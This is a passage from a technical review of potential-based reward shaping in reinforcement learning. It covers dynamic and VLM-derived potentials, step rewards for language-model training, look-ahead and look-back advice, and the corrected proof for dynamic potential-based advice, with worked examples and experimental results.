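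In the main comparison, on five tasks with five runs each, agents with VLM-PBRS learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. On the button-pressing task, they also outperformed agents with a detailed human-designed reward. RL-VLM-F, a rival method that adds the learned score directly to the reward, did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

The vision-language models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and often wrong. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The models scored 75.3% on opening a microwave but only 59.4% on the button, and they did slightly worse than that rule on opening a drawer and a door. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Shaping improved performance only slightly on the drawer and door tasks.

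The strongest test of safety used deliberately bad labels. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with an artificial labeller of fixed accuracy and did 20 training runs at each accuracy level. Agents with mostly wrong labels started out worse than unshaped agents, but they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong. They ended up ahead of the unshaped agents, perhaps because any consistent shaping signal makes exploration less aimless.

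### Which potentials to recompute

The agents in these tests learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they repeatedly draw random batches. VLM-PBRS keeps up to 200,000 transitions and revises the potential every 4,000 steps, so one transition can stay in the buffer through dozens of revisions. Bahrpeyma counts replay buffers among the parts of modern systems that make shaping's guarantees conditional. Whether the potentials still cancel depends on which ones the program recomputes.

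Suppose γ = 1 and a route passes through state s1, whose potential was 1 when the agent stored the transitions and is now 5.

| What the program recomputes | Added on arrival | Subtracted on departure | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both potentials of each transition | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the arrival potential | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither; both transitions predate the revision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither; the departure comes from a later episode | 1 | 5 | −4 |

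Recomputing only the arrival potential gives every route through s1 a false gain of 4. This mistake is easy to make because Devlin and Kudenko's rule for dynamic potentials stores the current state's potential, and deep-learning code evaluates the next state afresh anyway to bootstrap. More training does not help, because the error is in the rewards.

Leaving all the stored rewards unchanged follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule within one episode. But a learner with a replay buffer bootstraps across episodes, so it can combine an old transition into s1 with a new one out of s1. This produces the false loss in the last row.

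VLM-PBRS avoids both errors by recomputing every stored shaping reward each time the potential is revised. Between revisions, the agent trains with an ordinary fixed potential. The paper's conclusion about optimal policies is right, but it follows from the original 1999 theorem, applied separately to each version of the potential. The paper instead cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, which does not cover this scheme.

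Recomputing also reduces the problem of mixed offsets in a Q-table, where rarely tried actions keep values from old potentials. The learner keeps retraining those actions under the new potential as long as they remain in the replay buffer.

Revising the potential still affects learning for a while. Suppose the network has learned the correct shaped values for the old potential, so its values at s1 are 1 below the task values. When the potential rises to 5, arriving at s1 earns 5, but the learner still bootstraps from values that are only 1 too low. Every action that leads to s1 therefore looks better by 4 until the learner has lowered its values at s1 by another 4. A new potential guides the agent through this temporary advantage, which never fully disappears if revisions come faster than the network can adjust its values. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes in the rewards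 may hinder convergence, and Bahrpeyma calls the relation between the pace of revision and the stability of the learner unresolved.

Other routine processing can also stop shaping rewards from cancelling. Standard Atari software clips each reward to its sign (+1, 0 or −1). If a program did this after adding the shaping reward, two gains of 0.3 followed by a loss of 0.6 would sum to 1 instead of 0, and the agent could collect extra reward by raising the potential in small steps and lowering it in one large step. The program therefore has to add the shaping reward after clipping.

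### A constant that changes only the learning

With neural networks, even a change to the potential that carries no information can decide whether the agent learns. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the potential of every state except the terminal ones, which stay at zero. Each ordinary step then earns an extra γc − c = (γ − 1)c, and the step that ends an episode earns an extra −c. Over a whole episode, these discounted extras sum to −c, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the designer instead adds (γ − 1)c to every reward, including the last, longer episodes collect more of it, which can change the optimal policy.

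Müller and Kudenko (2025) used this freedom to make the first update to each action informative. They choose the extra reward per step, b, and set c = b/(γ − 1). In a task that gives −1 per step, with initial Q-values of 0, almost any action looks bad after one try, whether or not it raised the potential. Setting b = 1 cancels the −1, so the sign of the first update depends only on the potential. More generally, they recommend b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where Q_init is the initial Q-value and r is the usual reward per step. With a table of Q-values, a designer could get the same effect by changing the starting values, as Wiewiora showed, but a neural network's starting values are hard to set.

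On a grid with a reward only at the goal and γ = 0.95, Q-learning agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial Q-values. When each step gave −1, some runs with the matching b converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. With initial values of 0, this b corresponds to c = −20, so any step that ends an episode earns an extra 20, even if the episode ends because of the time limit. Some agents kept returning to the square where the time limit had once ended an episode.

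Müller and Kudenko then trained DQN agents on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to leave a valley and each step gives −1, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. The best policies came from b = 1, which raises every policy's return by exactly 100. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and each step gives +1, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with b above zero hardly learned.

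Adding a constant to the potential also changes which improvements earn a positive reward. If the potential rises from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward is γδ − (1 − γ)Φ. With Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, any improvement smaller than about 0.009 earns a negative reward. If the potential is negative, small steps backwards earn a positive reward. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially with progress, which makes small steps easier to tell apart.

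### Step rewards for language models

Researchers now apply the same theory to language-model training. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the response is complete. Often a program checks only the final answer, so researchers look for ways to reward earlier steps. Several 2026 papers cite the 1999 theorem for this purpose.

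Some papers state the conditions for potential-based shaping in full. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires bounded potentials, a shaping discount equal to the task's, and a terminal potential of zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026), on learning to control the software around a language model, proves that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average starting potential. Its experiments set the potential to zero throughout, so they do not test shaping.

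Other papers make weaker claims. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predicted response length and recommends freezing the predictor, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a predictor that changes with the policy. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), where a proof checker supplies the feedback, uses the potential form as a guide to good step rewards, not as a guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko's form of dynamic shaping preserves the optimal policies, so *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is too pessimistic when it lists dynamic shaping among methods that give up policy invariance to improve learning.

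The terminal condition is easy to overlook. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the guarantee for any function of the potential form, without a condition on the potential at the end of the episode. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also omit the condition in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, which invalidates a theorem.

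Zhang and colleagues train a model to score the quality of reasoning, and use the score to adjust the reward for correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times the score, which lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. For the proof, they write the bonus as a sum of potential differences, with the potential equal to the quality score if the final answer is correct and to zero otherwise. The intermediate terms cancel and the start term is zero, which leaves

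γ^T × (score of the finished response, if correct).

This is an end term, and it makes up the entire bonus. If the terminal potential were zero, as the theorem requires, the shaping would sum to zero for every response. The potential is also not a function of the state, because nobody knows halfway through a response whether its final answer will be correct.

A small example contradicts the theorem. Two correct responses with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 both earn 1 from the plain reward, so both are optimal. With the bonus they earn 0.86 and 0.98, and only the second is optimal. This is harmless if the model can learn to answer every solvable problem correctly, since it then picks the best-scored of the correct responses. But a model of limited ability may have to choose between accuracy and style, and the bonus can favor the less accurate approach. Being right 80% of the time with a score of 0.3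 earns 0.688 on average, while being right 75% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.735. Since a correct answer always earns between 0.8 and 1, the policy that is best with the bonus still has at least 80% of the highest achievable accuracy.

Compared with the plain reward, the bonus raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.0% to 46.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20.4% to 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that their reward is useful, but it is designed to change which responses are best.

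The invariance theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to obtain a potential. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this for a natural choice of potential, the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response equal credit. Singh and colleagues cut each response at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and used the share of correct ones as the value at that point. They then gave each segment extra credit equal to the change in value across it. This extra credit has the form of an undiscounted potential difference, but the algorithm applies it only to that segment, not to earlier ones.

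On mathematics problems with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this reward gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so with the same number of generated tokens it allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO, and accuracy was 14.3 points lower. At equal training time it was 7.8 points lower. The deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.8 points when only one continuation was sampled from each cut.

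## Advice about actions: look-ahead and look-back

A state-only potential can favor an action only through the state it leads to. Designers often know something about the actions themselves. In Mountain Car, for example, a good rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving. A potential based on the distance to the flag gives the wrong advice whenever the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Demonstrations are also advice about actions, since they record what an expert did in each state.

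Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the potential a function of both state and action, Φ(s,a), and derived two forms of shaping reward from it. Look-ahead advice compares the current action's potential with that of the next action, and look-back advice compares it with that of the previous action. In both forms, the intermediate potentials cancel when the discounted shaping rewards are summed, but the remaining terms differ.

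### Look-ahead advice

The shaping reward for look-ahead advice is

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a),

where a' is the next action. Adding up these rewards from step t onwards gives

[γΦ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t,a_t)] + γ[γΦ(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) − Φ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})] + …

If the end term vanishes, as it does with bounded potentials in an endless discounted task or a zero potential at terminal states, telescoping leaves only −Φ(s_t,a_t). For every policy, therefore,

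shaped Q(s,a) = original Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

With a state potential, the offset was the same for every action in a state, so it could not affect the agent's choice. Here the offset differs between actions and lowers the values of the ones the advice recommends. This happens because the positive term for an advised action, γΦ(s',a'), is part of the previous step's reward. By the time the agent chooses a', that reward is in the past and only the deduction, −Φ(s',a'), lies ahead.

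Suppose moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0.8. The table shows the effects of correct advice, which gives left a potential of 0.5, and wrong advice, which gives right a potential of 0.5.

| Advice | Shaped value of left | Shaped value of right | Plain greedy choice | Choice after adding Φ back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | Left | Left |
| Left 0.5, right 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Right | Left |
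| Left 0, right 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | Left | Left |

A plain greedy agent chooses wrongly when the advice favours the best action over some other action by more than the true difference in their values. Correct advice can therefore cause mistakes, and wrong advice makes the agent prefer the right action by a wider margin.

The remedy in the 2003 paper is biased greedy selection, in which the agent chooses the action with the highest sum of shaped Q-value and potential. This sum equals the original Q-value, so the advice does not change the optimal policy. An agent that explores should apply its exploration rule to the same sum.

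In Q-learning, the learner must also use the biased greedy action as a' when bootstrapping. If it chose the action with the highest shaped Q-value alone, it would learn the value of a policy it should not follow. In the example with correct advice, it would value arriving in the state at 0.8, as if it would then move right, although the state is worth 1.

### The same effect as a different starting table

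Wiewiora had shown that shaping with a state potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting Q-values. Look-ahead advice with biased selection has the same property. Compare a learner that receives the advice, with table Q, to one that receives only the task reward, with table Q'. At the start, let Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a) for every state and action. After a step with task reward r, the advised learner's error is

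r + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a) = r + γQ'(s',a') − Q'(s,a).

The right-hand side is the other learner's error, so both tables change by the same amount and, by induction, still differ by Φ(s,a) after every update. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, the current action has a potential of 0.5, the next action has a potential of 1, and the step earns no task reward. If the advised learner's table starts at zero, its error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and its entry for the current action rises from 0 to 0.2. The other learner's entry rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

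The advised learner chooses actions by Q + Φ, which equals the other learner's Q-table, so the two behave identically under any selection rule. With state potentials, this held only for rules that depend on the differences between Q-values.

Look-ahead advice therefore has the same convergence guarantee as ordinary tabular Q-learning, even if the advice is bad. The best potential is the optimal Q-function, because a Q-table of zeros is then already correct.

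Look-ahead advice is mainly useful with neural networks, whose starting values are hard to set. With a network, the advised learner is equivalent to one that computes its Q-values as Φ(s,a) plus the network's output, because the errors are equal, as above, and adding a fixed function to a network's output doesn't change its gradient. The network then has to learn only the difference between the advice and the true values. The equivalence doesn't extend to a network trained beforehand to output Φ, because each update to a network changes many estimates at once.

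### Robot demonstrations as advice

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, applied biased selection to robot arms, whose actions are continuous. They note that the shaped task generally has a different optimal policy from the original. They trained a potential on demonstrations to give high values to actions like the demonstrator's. One version uses a normalizing flow, which estimates how probable each state-action pair is. The other uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to tell real examples from generated ones.

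An agent with continuous actions cannot compare every action. Wu and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm in which one network, the actor, learns to output actions to which two other networks, the critics, assign high values. The critics learn from the shaped reward, and the actor performs biased greedy selection by using gradient ascent to maximise the critic's value plus Φ(s,a).

In simulated tasks, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole or pick up an object and place it at a target. Each condition had five runs. TD3 without advice never found the goal, and an agent that just copied the demonstrations succeeded only from some starting positions. The agents with advice learned both tasks, although one of the five runs with the GAN potential failed.

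A simpler version of the peg task tested misleading advice. Some demonstrations lifted the peg too high, and others pushed it off the best route at points it had to pass through. Both kinds of shaping still led to the optimal policy. A rival method added a penalty for departing from the demonstrations, and its result depended on the weight of that penalty. For shaping, this test is better evidence of safety than one with good advice, because an agent that simply followed the potential would have failed.

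On a real arm with a fixed starting position, the agent with GAN shaping found a good policy in about 200 episodes, while plain TD3 failed. Its performance then fell temporarily because it tried to shorten the path and the peg hit the holder more often. Wu and colleagues warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrated actions can trap the actor in a local maximum. The guarantee assumes the actor finds the global maximum of the sum.

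### Look-back advice

Look-back advice leaves the selection rule alone. Its shaping reward is

F = Φ(s_t,a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ,

with the previous potential set to zero at the first step of an episode. An advised action now earns its potential at once, and the next step takes it back. The division by γ makes up for the delay.

From step t onwards, the sum is

[Φ(s_t,a_t) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ] + γ[Φ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t,a_t)/γ] + …

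In an endless discounted task with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ remains. The agent has already taken the previous action when it chooses the current one, so this offset is the same for all current actions. If γ = 0.9 and the previous action had a potential of 0.45, the values of 1 and 0.8 in the earlier example become 0.5 and 0.3, so plain greedy choice still picks the better action.

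A Q-table usually does not record the previous action, so its entry for (s,a) contains an offset averaged over all the ways the agent reached s. This average is the same for every action in s if the policy is fixed and depends only on s. While the policy is changing, entries updated at different times can contain different averages, which causes the same kind of error that old potentials in the Q-table cause under dynamic shaping.

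Wiewiora and colleagues concluded that look-back advice needs an on-policy learner such as Sarsa. Suppose that in every state the advised action has a potential of 1 and the others 0, and that the agent follows the advice on 90% of its steps and otherwise explores. The deduction for the previous action then averages 0.9/γ in each state. Q-learning estimates the value of a greedy policy, which may follow the advice on every step. That policy earns 1 for each action but loses only 0.9 on the next step, after discounting, so it seems to gain 0.1 per step. This gain would disappear if the agent always followed the advice, because the deductions would then average 1/γ. Sarsa's estimates include the exploratory steps, so on average the gains and deductions match.

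### Where look-back advice can go wrong

The 2003 paper does not prove that learning with look-back advice converges to the right policy. Two small calculations show what such a proof would have to address. They apply the definition directly and are not from the papers discussed here.

The end of an episode is one difficulty. Write Φ_k for the potential of the action at step k. Over an episode of three steps, the shaping rewards add up to

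Φ_0 + γ[Φ_1 − Φ_0/γ] + γ²[Φ_2 − Φ_1/γ] = γ²Φ_2.

Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards from look-back advice add up to γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1},a_{N−1}), because no later step subtracts the potential of the last action. This can make a worse exit look better. Suppose one exit has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and another has a reward of 0.8 and a potential of 0.5. The second exit then totals 1.3, against 1 for the first. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks the exit's task reward by the same factor. The program can correct this by subtracting Φ(s_{N−1},a_{N−1}) from the last reward, which is the counterpart of setting a state potential to zero at terminal states.

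Bootstrapping is the other difficulty, and it can occur even when the last action has a potential of zero. Suppose an undiscounted episode has two steps. In the first state, going left gives a reward of 0 and going right gives 0.5. Both lead to the same second state, where the only action ends the episode with no reward. The advice wrongly gives left a potential of 1, and all other potentials are zero. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent goes left.

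| First action | Task return | Shaped return over the whole episode | Value that one-step Sarsa learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − p |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − p |

The shaped returns rank the actions correctly, but one-step Sarsa does not use whole returns. It adds the first reward to its estimate for the second state, which has only one entry. The second reward is −1 after a left move and 0 after a right move, so the entry settles at the average, −p. Sarsa therefore subtracts p from the values of both actions, when it should subtract 1 from left only. Left continues to look better by 0.5, whatever the value of p, even though learning is on-policy and the agent tries every action.

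The error comes from an incomplete state. If the state includes the previous state and action, look-back advice becomes ordinary potential-based shaping. Give each such extended state the potential

Ψ = Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ.

The standard shaping reward γΨ_{t+1} − Ψ_t is then exactly the look-back reward, and the 1999 theorem applies. The theorem also requires Ψ = 0 at the end of an episode, which gives the same final correction as before. With this memory, the second state in the example has separate entries for arrivals by left and by right, and the learner ranks the actions correctly. An off-policy learner would be safe too. Learning from complete returns also removes the bootstrapping error, but still requires the final correction.

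### Which advice suits which form

Wiewiora and colleagues compared the two forms in a 10 by 10 gridworld. Look-ahead advice worked better when the potential mainly expressed preferences between states, and look-back advice when it mainly expressed preferences between actions in the same state.

The timing of the rewards explains the difference. For example, a potential might be 2 for all actions in one region and 5 for all actions in a better one, with γ = 0.9. Under look-ahead advice, the step from the first region into the second earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, which credits the right action immediately. Under look-back advice, the same step earns 2 − 2/0.9, or about −0.2, if the previous action was also in the first region. The gain of 5 − 2/0.9, or about 2.8, comes one step later, whatever the agent does there. The agent then needs further experience to learn that the earlier step deserved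 the credit.

Suppose the potential is 1 for the advised action in every state and 0 for the others. Under look-back advice, the agent receives 1 more reward on a step when it takes the advised action than when it takes another. Look-ahead advice is equivalent to starting the value table at 1 for advised actions and 0 for the rest, which can be far from the true values. If each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the entries for the advised actions gradually fall as the agent learns. Once they fall below 0, the agent turns to actions it has not yet tried, including bad ones. The advice ranks the actions correctly, but a starting table also needs values of about the right size.

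A designer needs access to the agent's action-selection rule to use look-ahead advice, but look-back advice requires access only to the agent's rewards.

### Advice for agents that learn a policy directly

Biased greedy selection assumes that the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters of a policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. The resulting policy can be stochastic, meaning that it chooses actions at random with learned probabilities. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) extends look-ahead and look-back advice to these methods.

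They first used the usual telescoping argument to prove that shaping with a state potential preserves stochastic optimal policies. They also extended Wiewiora's equivalence to soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for task return. This equivalence holds when values are stored in a table but, they note, may fail with function approximators.

Look-ahead advice biases REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that updates from the whole return at the end of an episode. The advice lowers the return by Φ(s_t,a_t), apart from an end term, so training would make advised actions less probable. Adding this amount back removes the bias, but it also cancels the shaping exactly, so the agent learns as if there were no advice.

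Xiao and colleagues therefore used an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value of each state, V(s). After each step, the actor learns from an estimate of the return instead of waiting for the actual return. Their rules for the two forms of advice are as follows.

- For look-ahead advice, the critic learns from the shaped reward, and the actor's update adds Φ(s,a) back. The actor's estimate of the return is r + γΦ(s',a') + γV(s').
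- For look-back advice, the actor's update adds nothing back. Its estimate is r + Φ(s,a) − Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})/γ + γV(s').

They justify the second rule by proving that adding back the average potential of the previous action would not change the expected update. That average depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action. Because the action probabilities always sum to 1, such a term cannot favour any action on average.

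The proof is correct, but it does not show that the actor's update is unbiased. The actor's estimate includes Φ(s,a) in full, and the later deduction has to come from V(s'). A critic whose only input is the current state can only learn the average deduction over all the ways of reaching that state. In the two-step example, the critic learns a value of −p for the second state, so the actor's estimates are 1 − p for left and 0.5 − p for right. Training therefore favours left, the worse action.

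Look-ahead advice does not have this problem. Its offset in the next state depends on the action the agent takes there, and the policy chooses that action from the state alone. A critic that takes only the state as input can therefore learn the correct average.

Xiao and colleagues' main theorem bounds the slope of the true return, at any point where training can settle, by a constant times the critic's error. If the critic is accurate, the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer improve it, though this may be only a local optimum. The theorem assumes a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features and an actor that learns more slowly than the critic.

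They prove the theorem for look-ahead advice and state that the proof for look-back advice is similar. But under look-back advice, the correct shaped value of a state depends on the previous action. A critic without that information has an error that more features of the current state cannot remove, and a bound that includes this error does not guarantee a good policy. In the two-step example, the correct shaped value of the second state is −1 after left and 0 after right.

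### Good results from look-back advice

In the experiments, look-back advice nevertheless did best. The first task was a 10 by 10 grid with a row of puddles that the agent had to jump over. Each jump succeeded with probability 0.2. The reward was -0.05 for each action and 1,000 for reaching the goal. The action potential was large for moves towards the goal. For a fair comparison, its average over the actions in each state equalled the state potential.

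Agents with look-back advice learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 for agents without advice. A state potential helped slightly. Look-ahead advice sped up the first few episodes, but those agents then slowed down and needed about as many episodes as agents without advice.

Two squares next to the goal look the same to the agent, but an optimal policy can still be deterministic, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues say. An agent that always approaches through the same one of the two squares can take a fixed action there and still follow a shortest route. The task is therefore a weaker test of learning stochastic policies than they intended.

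The second task was a version of Mountain Car with continuous force, in which the agent is penalized for the energy it uses to push and receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. An agent can easily learn to stay at the bottom of the valley. The advice was to push in the direction the car is already moving, and any such push had a potential of 1. Each method was run ten times.

| Method | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
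|---|---|
| No advice | 1 of 10 |
| State potential based on position | 2 of 10 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 of 10 |
| Look-back advice | 10 of 10 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-ahead advice suffers because it depends on the next action, so a good action can look bad if the agent follows it with a poor one. Judging from the formulas, another reason may be that the potential of the current action cancels out of the actor's estimate. The actor is therefore never directly rewarded for taking an advised action, whereas look-back advice rewards it by the action's full potential.

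The bias of look-back advice may also have contributed. In Mountain Car, a gentle push in the direction of motion earns 1 and incurs an energy penalty of less than 1, so an agent that usually rests has an immediate reason to move. Later, when the agent usually follows the advice, the critic predicts a deduction of about 1 after every step. An agent that then ignores the advice receives the deduction without having earned the 1, so the bias toward following the advice persists even after the critic has settled. This bias helps when the advice is good, as it was in both tasks. Neither task tested whether an agent could overcome misleading look-back advice.

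Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) extended the method to several agents in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, each agent's critic takes the states and actions of all the agents as input, and the potential can depend on them too. They proved that the critics' and actors' parameters converge, and bounded the slope of each agent's true return as before. Their proof of the bound uses the look-ahead relation between shaped and original Q-values. But their experiments with action advice all used look-back advice, because the stored experience did not include the next action and noisy estimates of it could make the agents' rewards oscillate.

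The multi-agent tasks involved chasing a faster prey, spreading out to cover a set of landmarks, and reaching a target without revealing it to an adversary. The advice favoured movement towards each agent's target. Agents with advice learned faster and obtained higher rewards than agents with the task reward alone, and they also did better than agents trained with a method that spreads the final reward over the episode. All of this training used MADDPG, which learns off-policy from a replay buffer, so the experiments do not meet the on-policy condition of the 2003 paper. The results show that the advice was useful, but they do not show that it left the optimal policies unchanged.

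### How later papers describe the advice

Look-ahead advice is unsafe without biased selection, which later accounts often leave out. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) states the condition correctly: the agent must act greedily on the sum of the shaped Q-value and Φ(s,a). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also explains that the agent has to add the potential back.

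The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the look-ahead form "also valid" and more expressive than a state potential, but does not mention the change to action selection that it requires. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise presents state-action potentials as a straightforward extension of the 1999 result. A reader who followed either description and kept plain greedy action selection would get the reversed ranking in the left-right example.

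*Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) proposes a network that produces potentials and suggests using look-ahead advice to speed up learning further. It describes adding the shaping reward to the task reward but includes no step that adds the potential back. If implemented as described, with ordinary greedy choice, the method is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Bahrpeyma makes the opposite mistake in an August 2026 review that covers both forms, concluding that, to be sound, such advice "must modify action selection rather than the reward". Look-ahead advice has to change both, while look-back advice changes only the reward. If an agent using look-ahead advice added Φ(s,a) when choosing actions but received no shaping reward, its Q-values would approach the original ones, and it would choose by original Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a). In the example, wrong advice that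 gives the action "right" a potential of 0.5 would then make that action look better, at 1.3 to 1, however long the agent trained.

Some evidence suggests that advice works best when it directly influences the agent's choice of actions. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, cites Knox and Stone's comparison of ways to use human feedback. Methods did better the more directly they affected action selection, and worse the more they affected each update of the Q-values. This finding concerns how well agents learn and doesn't show that the optimal policy is preserved. A bias in action selection with no matching shaping reward preserves the optimal policy only if it eventually fades or becomes too small to change which action is best.

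## Converting arbitrary advice into potentials, and the error in the proof

Look-ahead and look-back advice both require the designer to express advice as a potential, but people more naturally express it as a reward, such as one point whenever a robot turns towards the door. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) introduced dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which converts any advice reward into a state-action potential while the agent learns. The method was meant to make the shaping reward match the advice without changing the optimal policy. DPBA can speed up learning when the advice is good, but the proof that it preserves the optimal policy contains an error.

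Using the advice itself as the potential would be simpler, but the advice can cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent then takes it again, the undiscounted look-ahead reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0. To avoid this, the expert would have to know which states follow which.

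### Learning a potential from the advice

DPBA looks for a potential whose discounted differences reproduce the advice. Write A(s,a) for the advice reward. The potential should satisfy

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = A(s,a), or equivalently Φ(s,a) = −A(s,a) + γΦ(s',a').

The second equation is the one for Q-values in a task with reward −A, so the agent can learn the potential the same way it learns its Q-values.

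The agent keeps one table for Q and another for Φ. Each step works as follows.

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the task reward r and the advice A(s,a), arrives in s', and chooses its next action a'.
2. It updates the potential with learning rate β: Φ_{t+1}(s,a) = Φ_t(s,a) + β[−A(s,a) + γΦ_t(s',a') − Φ_t(s,a)].
3. It computes the shaping reward F = γΦ_{t+1}(s',a') − Φ_t(s,a).
4. It updates Q(s,a) with Sarsa, using r + F as the reward.

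Good advice gives the recommended actions negative potentials. Look-ahead advice subtracts an action's potential from its Q-value, so a negative potential raises the Q-value and makes an agent that picks the highest Q-value more likely to choose that action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that F approaches the advice as Φ settles. While the potential is still changing,

F = A(s,a) + δ + γ[Φ_{t+1}(s',a') − Φ_t(s',a')],

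where δ is the potential's own learning error, the bracket in step 2. For a fixed policy, once the potential has settled, F equals A(s,a) plus γ times the difference between Φ(s',a') and its average. That difference averages to zero, so the expected shaping reward is exactly the advice. In practice the policy changes too, and Φ has to keep up with it. The 2015 paper therefore requires the learning rate for Q to become negligible compared with β.

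Harutyunyan and colleagues made a separate argument for safety. They summed the shaping rewards from time 0 and found that the sum telescopes to −Φ_0(s,a), where Φ_0 is the potential at the start of learning. Biased greedy selection would then only have to add Φ_0 back. If all potentials start at zero, there is nothing to add, so they concluded that plain greedy selection is safe whatever the advice.

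### The first experiments

The first test was a small version of the bicycle problem. The agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal. The advice gave 1 for every move right or down. Each method had 50 runs of 100 episodes, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode.

Agents that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time, because they found loops that let them collect the bonus repeatedly. Agents that received the same advice through DPBA learned to reach the goal much faster than agents without advice.

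The second test was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The agent received a penalty when the pole fell, and advice of 0.1 for pushing the cart the way the pole was leaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared five methods, again with 50 runs of 100 episodes each. They tuned γ separately for each method and also ran all of them with γ = 0.8. The table gives the average number of steps balanced in the last tenth of training.

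| Method | Best γ for the method | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 9,982 | 8,662 |

DPBA did best in both comparisons, but the task was a poor test of safety. An agent that collects advice forever also keeps the pole up forever, so adding the advice directly worked well too. DPBA's best γ was 0.4, and at that value a fall ten steps ahead counts for only about a ten-thousandth of its full penalty. The agent was therefore learning mostly from the advice, which was good in both experiments.

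### The offset is the current potential

Behboudian and colleagues identified the error in 2020. Harutyunyan was one of the co-authors. A Q-value at time t is the expected return from time t onwards, so the sum of shaping rewards has to start at t as well. Telescoping then gives

shaped Q(s,a) = original Q(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a).

The 2015 formula, with Φ_0, is correct only for the first action of the whole training run. Later, the potentials have moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions, so choosing the action with the highest Q-value can pick the wrong action. To recover the original ranking, the agent must add the current potential, Φ_t(s,a), to each Q-value. In episodic tasks, the terminal potential must also be zero.

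This problem does not arise with a dynamic potential that depends only on the state, because Φ(s,t) is then the same for every action. Bahrpeyma gives −Φ_0(s_0) as the total for such potentials, but this is the total for a whole trajectory from a fixed initial state, not the offset in the Q-values of states the agent reaches later.

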